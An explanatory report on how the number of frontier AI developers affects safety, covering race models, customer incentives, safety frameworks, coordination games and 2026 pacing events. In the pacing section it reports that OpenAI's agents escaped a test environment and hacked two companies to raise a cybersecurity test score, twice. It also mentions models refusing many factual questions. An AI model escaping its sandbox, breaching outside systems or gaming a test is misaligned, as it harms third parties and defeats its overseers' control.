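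Waiting may be good for the public even if it reduces the companies' joint profits. Choi and colleagues find that early release is usually the wrong choice when a catastrophe would greatly harm society. Their model assumes that companies can undo a release, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for an AI model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

### Language models playing the race

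In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play competing AI companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random. The leader won a prize of 100 but could lose everything it had earned, and the probability of that loss grew with its share of unsafe choices.

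Two small OpenAI models played in groups of three, four and five. The figures are the percentage of choices that were unsafe.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7 | 87.0 | 84.0 |

Neither model became steadily less careful as the group grew. The difference between the two models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. Instructions also had a larger effect than group size. Across seven models, changing a player's assigned attitude from cautious to risk-loving raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

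Pham and colleagues compared the models with people only in two-player races, so their data can't show whether people become more reckless as competitors are added. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time, while the models' averages ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for one of Google's Gemini models. People also varied much more among themselves. They tended to take more risks after an opponent had done so and when they were behind.

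The experiment is weak evidence about real companies. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so Pham and colleagues do not attribute the differences to group size alone. The players also may not have understood the game. In a separate test, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

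### The number of rivals or the closeness of the race

Armstrong and colleagues' model separates these two influences most clearly when every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's margin over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gives up if s is no higher than

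Δ/e,

and the leader chooses exactly that level, or total safety if Δ is greater than e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 10 percent, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 60 percent.

The number of teams, n, doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the risk only because the gap between the top two teams, on average μ/(n + 1), shrinks as teams are added. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk of disaster is 10 percent for two teams and 22 percent for five. With the same e and μ, extra teams reduced the risk when capabilities were private.

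A merger's effect on safety therefore depends on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, with e = 1. If the top two merge and keep the better team's capability, the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.6 and the leader's safety level rises from 10 to 60 percent. If the second and third merge and reach only 0.8, there is one fewer team but the leader's safety level stays at 10 percent. If pooling their resources takes them to 0.88, the leader's safety level falls to 2 percent.

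*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reaches a similar result without changing the number of developers. In its model, developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. If computing becomes cheap enough for one developer, its rivals can no longer compete, and it can buy enough both to win and to be safe. As the price it pays approaches zero, so does the probability of disaster. But when better performance makes safety harder to achieve, a small subsidy can raise that probability, because the developer uses the cheaper computing to compete harder on performance.

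A wide lead can also make the followers less careful. Jensen and colleagues find that when performance and safety mostly improve together, and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the weaker developer is safer than subsidizing the leader. A developer left far behind has more reason to cut corners. When making a system safer reduces its performance, subsidizing the leader is usually safer, though subsidizing neither was safest when this trade-off was steepest. They tested these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

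The value of a small lead also matters. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive, so that a small lead is worth less, lowers the risk for three developers from 75 to 49 percent, slightly more than removing one developer does. In Polborn's example, reducing α, which sets how much a small lead is worth, from 30 to 3 lowers the risk for two developers from 42 to 7 percent. Adding three developers instead lowers it only to 32 percent. Both racing and waiting can occur with just two companies in Choi and colleagues' model and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. According to Gan, low risk sustains perpetual racing in the pacing model and high risk rules it out.

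In these models, how careful developers are depends more on how close the race is and how much a small lead is worth than on the number of rivals. The number still matters, because extra developers tend to narrow the leader's margin and can add new sources of accidents. But a count of developers, or an HHI, is a poor guide to how careful they will be. With Anthropic and OpenAI level at the top, a merger between two followers would raise concentration without giving either leader more time.

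Taken literally, Armstrong and colleagues' formula also implies that two tied developers would take no precautions. The 2026 safety report notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, so they must have reasons for care that the formula omits. The formula may also overstate how much caution a wide lead would bring, because it assumes, as Jensen and colleagues do, that a leader wants only to finish first. A company that also profits from having better AI sooner has a reason to hurry even when nobody is close behind.

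## Does competition reward companies for safer products?

Most race models leave out customers, who can give a developer a reason to be careful even when its rivals are close behind. A business that loses money because of a chatbot's faults can buy a different one, and a developer that expects this will spend money to prevent them. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues partly for this reason that the frontier needs more companies. One of the essay's examples is Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph in the 1880s. It charged 38 cents for a ten-word message when a twenty-word message cost 25 cents in England, and put profit ahead of maintaining its network.

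### How a fault costs a company sales

For competition to reward safety, customers must notice a fault and be able to buy a comparable product without it. Enough of them must then switch for the company to lose more in sales than it would have spent preventing the fault.

Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year on some kind of AI model and five companies share the market equally. Preventing a certain fault would cost each company $12 million. If a company left the fault in, half of its customers would notice, and a fifth of those would switch. The company would lose 10 percent of its $200 million in sales, or $20 million. Ignoring running costs, that is more than the cost of preventing the fault, so the company prevents it.

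A monopolist would make all $1 billion in sales, and its unhappy customers could only stop using the product. If 2 percent of those who noticed the fault stopped, the monopolist would lose $10 million and would save money by leaving the fault in place. Ten companies might also leave it in place, because each would have $100 million in sales and would lose $10 million, unless the larger choice of products led more people to switch.

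Economists have found that competition can either strengthen or weaken companies' incentive to make safer products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews their research on accidents and market structure. When products are close substitutes, companies try to win each other's customers by being safer, and may even spend more on safety than it is worth to society. When products are poor substitutes, each company behaves more like a monopoly and takes less care. But if safety research is a fixed upfront cost, having more competitors reduces each company's sales and therefore its return on the research. Reputation also gives companies less incentive to be safe as the number of competitors grows.

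Much of the safety work on a frontier model is a fixed cost. If a developer spends $50 million teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, that cost is the same whether the developer has a million customers or a hundred million.

### Faults that customers don't punish

Buyers cannot see some faults in a product. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts how, in 1937, a drug company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. The company had checked the qualities its customers could judge. Similarly, a company that uses an AI model can see when it gives wrong answers, but not that the model would help one determined attacker in a thousand to make a weapon.

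Trout therefore expects competition to reduce hallucinations, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. Customers such as banks are reluctant to use unreliable AI for their most important work, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such reward, especially for a start-up that must increase revenue quickly.

Customers may even like a fault. The users whose preferences made GPT-4o sycophantic had been rewarding its flattery.

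Switching can also be difficult. A programmer who reaches models through OpenRouter can switch to another developer's model in minutes, but a hospital that has spent months testing one model would have to repeat the tests. Customers also need a safer product to switch to. Frazier holds that competition can improve safety only if customers have a wide choice of models, and concedes that the consumer market is far from offering this because OpenAI has about 60 percent of sales.

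The third weakness is that many victims are not customers. If a model being tested copied itself to other companies' servers and committed crimes there, the developer's customers might lose nothing. In cases of misuse, the customer causes the harm. A criminal who wants help with hacking will prefer the developer with the weakest safeguards, so competition for that customer rewards developers for being less careful.

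Evidence from pollution, which also mostly harms outsiders, is mixed. Trout cites a 1986 study that found companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, and later work that contradicts it.

Finally, a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $30 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $300 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million a year to remove the danger, even though society would gain.

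Trout considers whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many start-ups would fail. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain in 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. By July 2026, $20 billion was less than four months of Anthropic's sales. Limited assets are now a serious problem for the largest developers only in disasters that cost well over $20 billion.

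The threat of bankruptcy can encourage or discourage safety. A company has a strong reason to be careful if an accident is the most likely cause of its failure, but a reason to save money on precautions if the most likely cause is low profits. If fast followers pushed the leaders' profit margins close to zero, the leaders would have more reason to save money on precautions.

If one developer's model caused a disaster, customers and governments might also turn against its competitors, including those that had spent more on safety. Each developer therefore bears only part of the damage its carelessness could do. Trout, who proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in finding such failures. But the argument that customers do little to prevent rare harms to outsiders doesn't depend on that remedy.

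### Companies that build on a developer's model

Many businesses buy access to a frontier model and build their own products on it, so both they and the developer can invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer whose customers compete with each other. For example, the customers could be travel agencies that use a chatbot built on the model to answer questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer suffers no direct loss, but it can charge more for a safer model.

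The developer first decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then add training of their own and compete for customers. For each unit an agency sells, the accident costs that more training could prevent are

b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the amount of safety data the agency collects, n is the amount the developer collects, and b sets the size of the cost. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data are less useful to a travel agency than its own. The exponent β measures how fast extra data reduce accidents.

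In this model, competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. The agency gains from the sales it takes, but the other agencies' losses offset that gain for the industry as a whole.

If β is 1 and the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that each of two agencies wants 15 percent more safety data than would maximise industry profit. With five agencies, each wants 53 percent more.

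Five agencies can still be less safe than two, because an agency with more competitors sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. As long as the agencies do some of their own training, each product in the five-agency market is trained on 17 percent less safety data than in the two-agency market, and its preventable accident costs per sale are 21 percent higher. The effect can reverse when the developer has many customers, because one improvement to the model benefits all of them, and the developer may do so much training that the agencies do none.

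The developer may still invest too little, because it has to share the gains. If it has the same bargaining power as each agency, charges a subscription and has a ρ of 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. The agencies make up the difference with their own training, which costs the industry more. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay the developer to collect more data, but each negotiates separately.

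Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training. Harm to outsiders counts only if it costs an agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. The main model also has a single developer, so its results concern competition among companies that use AI, not among those that build frontier models.

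### Commitments that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards those abilities require. Customers put little pressure on companies to prevent rare disasters, so these documents are a good place to look for signs that competition weakens safety.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could create unprecedented ones. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards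 "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The stated purpose of this last condition is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience honest customers and protect few people. But OpenAI would be judging the effect of a change it would profit from. The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer also sets a low minimum. If that developer's safeguards blocked 60 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle reduce its own from 99 percent to 61.

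The number of developers matters because one careless rival is enough to trigger the clause. If each rival had an independent 10 percent chance of releasing such a model in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be 19 percent with two rivals and 57 percent with eight.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on an online forum, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

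Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also made the company's safeguards depend on what rivals do. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower them if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

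This is the most direct evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment, since a senior executive gave competition as a reason. The new condition also resembles the race models, in which only a developer with a clear lead can be careful without being overtaken. The condition would have been hard to meet in October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were tied.

Other changes are harder to attribute to rivals. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through product rules and by supporting wider measures in society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, objected that no such measures could cope with the most extreme level of persuasion described in the first version.

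Testing may also have become shorter. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up, while experts would continue doing deeper studies. A shorter review isn't necessarily worse, because automated tests can save time without losing accuracy, but it leaves less time to investigate a surprising result.

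In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Safety that helps to sell a model

Companies have also accepted burdens that their rivals could have avoided. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept its framework and required stronger safeguards for the release.

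Some of these safeguards require substantial computing power or delay research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored activity. OpenAI also kept a significant number of Astra's research tasks on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

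Anthropic gave up sales for safety in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Those organisations were given access so that they could secure their own software. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction delayed general access to this class of model by about two months. Anthropic may have acted out of concern for outsiders, since most victims of hacking would not have been its customers. But restraint may also win a company the trust of governments and large businesses, so we can't tell from this episode how much Anthropic was willing to sacrifice.

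Large businesses do demand some protection. According to Trout, developers can hardly sell to them without liability and cyber insurance. These policies probably cover most of the small accidents that AI has caused so far. But they exclude losses from war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for each claim. Buyers who insist on insurance therefore give developers much more reason to prevent ordinary faults than catastrophes.

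Published test results can help buyers see hidden faults. OpenAI and Anthropic release system cards with their main models, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. A developer takes a commercial risk when it publishes a bad result, but developers choose many of the tests themselves. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property.

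Rivals have good reasons to look for faults that a developer would miss or play down. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. A monopolist would have no rival to run such tests, though a government institute could do some of the same testing.

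### Would a developer without rivals be more careful?

Every frontier developer has rivals, so today's companies can't be compared with one that has none. The closest substitute is OpenAI's own history. Its safety reviews reportedly became shorter during the period when it lost the wide lead it had with GPT-4, as the race models would predict.

But over the same period OpenAI also began to update its models more often, and by Trout's figures its annual revenue rose from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024. With so many customers waiting, it would have gained from releasing models quickly even without rivals.

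Differences between companies are another source of evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. These were the overall grades in the December 2025 edition:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

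All eight companies compete, so competition alone can't explain why some are more careful. The three with the best grades also make the most capable models. This fits Jensen and colleagues' finding that developers far behind the leader have more reason to cut corners. But the leaders also have more money for safety research, and the Chinese companies work under different laws. The index partly measures how much a company publishes, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI, which is the kind of harm customers are least able to punish.

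The grades also don't show that safety increases sales. Anthropic and OpenAI earn far more than other specialist AI companies, but their models are also better. Frazier suggests that business leaders may adopt xAI's Grok more slowly than comparable versions of ChatGPT because they think Grok is riskier, but he gives no sales figures.

The law also influences which dangers companies address. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. It covers harmful manipulation, which is similar to a danger OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework a year earlier. Regulation is the most likely reason for its return, and a monopolist would have had to obey the same rules. OpenAI still describes its approach to this danger as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

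A serious safety failure at one of two equally capable companies would be a better test of whether customers reward safety. OpenAI's situation in the summer of 2026 comes close. It acknowledged an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which led it to pause some of its research and tighten security. Its annualised revenue still rose between August and October. But OpenAI was also introducing its more capable Astra model at about that time, so some customers may have left over the incident while others joined for the new model. If so, OpenAI lost less revenue because of the incident than it gained for other reasons.

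## Is it easier for a few companies to slow down together?

Customers give developers little reason to prevent disasters that mainly hurt other people. An agreement between rivals might do more, because a developer that spent longer on safety would not fall behind if the others did the same. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, though not necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. But each company must trust the others to keep the agreement, which in theory is easier in a small group.

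### The temptation to defect

Economists study such agreements with repeated games. Suppose n firms together gain G in every period in which all of them cooperate, and they share it equally. A firm that defects takes the whole of G once and gets nothing afterwards, because cooperation ends. Let δ, the discount factor, be what $1 next period is worth to a firm now. Cooperating for ever is worth (G/n)/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth G, so cooperation holds when

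δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

In a larger group, each firm gets a smaller share of the gain by cooperating but could still take all of it by defecting, so each has to care more about the future for cooperation to last. If every firm also checks on every other, a group of n firms has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to verify.

| Firms | Lowest discount factor | Pairs to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 10 |
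| 9 | 0.89 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 45 |

Counting nine frontier developers instead of three multiplies the number of pairs by twelve.

A period in this game is the time a defector has before the others notice and respond, so fast detection can make up for impatience. Suppose a firm values a dollar next year at 50 cents. If its rivals need a year to notice a defection, δ is 0.5 and only two firms can cooperate. If they notice within a month, δ is about 0.94 and up to 17 can.

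Cooperation is harder when firms are unequal. A firm that receives a share s of the gain will cooperate only if its discount factor, the weight it puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's, is at least 1 − s. If two leaders get 45 percent each and a third firm gets 10 percent, the third needs a discount factor of at least 0.9, the same as each firm would need in a market of ten equal firms. A highly concentrated market can therefore still contain a small developer with a strong reason to defect.

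The standard model leaves out several features of AI, and the most important is that one defection might end the game. A developer whose models speed up its own research could use a few months of secret progress to get permanently ahead, and its rivals could then no longer punish it. Suppose a defector has a probability q of keeping the whole gain for ever, and otherwise gets nothing after the first period. Cooperation now requires

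1/n ≥ (1 − δ) + δq.

With δ at 0.9, two firms can cooperate if q is no more than 44 percent. The limit falls to 11 percent for five firms and to zero for ten. Even if firms value the future as much as the present, n firms can cooperate only if q is no more than 1/n, so greater patience doesn't solve the problem.

The model also assumes that the firms themselves receive the benefit of cooperating. Much of the benefit of safer AI goes to the public, so a developer may gain more from defecting than the whole group gains from pacing. If defecting is worth twice the group's gain, two firms need a discount factor of 0.75 and five need 0.9. But a defection that causes a disaster could ruin the defector too, which would make defecting less attractive.

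### When disaster would ruin both firms

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model that shared danger with two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing safety research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. Pausing doesn't remove this danger immediately, because the existing models remain too capable until the threshold catches up.

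Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. Each firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together. The danger appears in the results as an "effective hazard", the constant risk of disaster per unit of time that would make racing as costly as the actual, changing risk does.

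If both firms race instead of advancing at speed g, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below this figure, racing is more profitable for both and pacing cannot last. If only the leader slows to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. When the effective hazard is above this higher figure, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the results are:

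| Effective hazard | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

For hazards between 0.5 and 1, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the rival will never slow down, letting it catch up and then racing again is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the rival will pace once the two are level, letting it catch up leads to permanent safety and is worth more than racing.

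The pacing equilibrium therefore requires the leader to give up its lead. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and then both firms advance only as fast as safety research does. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever. Faster safety research and greater concern for future profits both make pacing easier to sustain.

The model always has two firms, so it doesn't show what happens when more join. A third firm would probably make it harder to slow down together. The danger depends on the most capable firm, so two firms that slowed down would gain little safety if a third overtook them.

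### Hidden progress and verification

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a company could break an agreement without its rivals noticing. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by letting each firm see the other's capability only after a delay of L. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of L(1 − g) and keeps it even if its rival then races too.

This delay doesn't matter if the danger is so low that pacing can't last anyway, or so high that slowing down is worthwhile regardless. For dangers in between, pacing survives only if the delay is below some limit. With the values used above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6, the formula gives a limit of 0.09 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is 0.61, about seven times as long. The units are abstract, but the comparison shows that pacing can survive much more secrecy when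 the danger is greater.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this the first step of his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed giving staff from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators would check training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

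Evaluators also need something they can measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a developer cuts the share of computing power it uses for capability research from 64 percent to 19 percent and moves most of the difference to serving customers. It could then develop new capabilities more slowly while still using its computers to earn money.

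OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so developers would promise not to train models below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that developers could game such a limit, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Every Z in the test text would sharply raise the model's measured perplexity, even though it had lost almost no useful ability.

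Companies would also have to agree on when a pause begins and ends. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a pause begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer stops work on it, and the others stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger and the model meets defined safety thresholds. In one version, every company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, partly because a direct agreement between competitors is more likely to break antitrust law.

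A shared auditor would also reduce the disadvantage of having more companies. It would inspect three companies instead of three pairs, or nine companies instead of 36 pairs, so its workload would grow only in proportion to the number of companies.

### The calls and delays of 2026

In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

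In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It thought stopping alone would change which company led without giving society a way to decide what should happen next.

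In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training.

A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary endorsing the request, stresses that the signatories were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,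 OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had also signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In early September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards.

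Amodei published his call for pacing in mid-September. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He wanted evaluators placed inside companies first. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and later democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

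Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Together with Amodei, they run the AI work of four of the five best-resourced frontier developers. The heads of fifty companies would be unlikely to reach a common position so quickly. But Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An agreement that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader most, so other companies may doubt the leader's motives or demand a chance to catch up first.

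Later in September, OpenAI paused training a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House, but it is much weaker than a joint slowdown. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

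*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also let the government block dangerous training, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

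He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

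### How much time the delays buy

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will barely postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company keeps finding improvements it can use later.

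Waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the process by which AI speeds up AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
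| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capability research | About a year to an explosion in AI capability | Larsen and Dean |

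These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent. Lifland's estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies apply them throughout the coming acceleration. Even so, the figures suggest that Anthropic's voluntary steps fall far short of the year or two Amodei wants. The six weeks may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to prevent a theft or find a fault in its training.

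The pauses in 2026 were decisions by individual companies. OpenAI paused after its own security failures, and Anthropic paused voluntarily as a precaution. By early December, no leading developer had publicly made its slowdown part of a binding agreement with another. Having few competitors may have helped the companies' leaders agree that pacing development was desirable, but it didn't produce a joint slowdown.

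Amodei hopes that unilateral steps will spread through a race to the top, in which rivals raise their safety standards because customers, staff or regulators reward it. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually became more interested in the practice. This could work for a policy that is only a small burden, such as admitting evaluators, but it is less promising for a long pause that could leave a company behind the frontier. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

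### Developers outside an agreement

The main objection to slowing down together is that developers outside the agreement will catch up. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead to China if they slow down alone. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

Suppose the leaders are 12 months from a dangerous level of capability, and outsiders are 6 months behind them. If the leaders halve their speed, they will reach that level in 24 months, but outsiders that keep their usual pace will reach it in 18. However much the leaders slow down, they postpone the danger by at most 6 months, the length of their lead.

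In his November announcement, Amodei said that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, an agreement limited to American companies could gain at most a year, and probably less, because open-weight models lag by less time.

Moonshot and Z.ai could join an agreement and stop training new models, but they couldn't stop others from improving the open-weight models they have already published. Reaching the frontier that way would take a lot of computing power, so the success of an agreement depends more on Chinese developers with large data centres.

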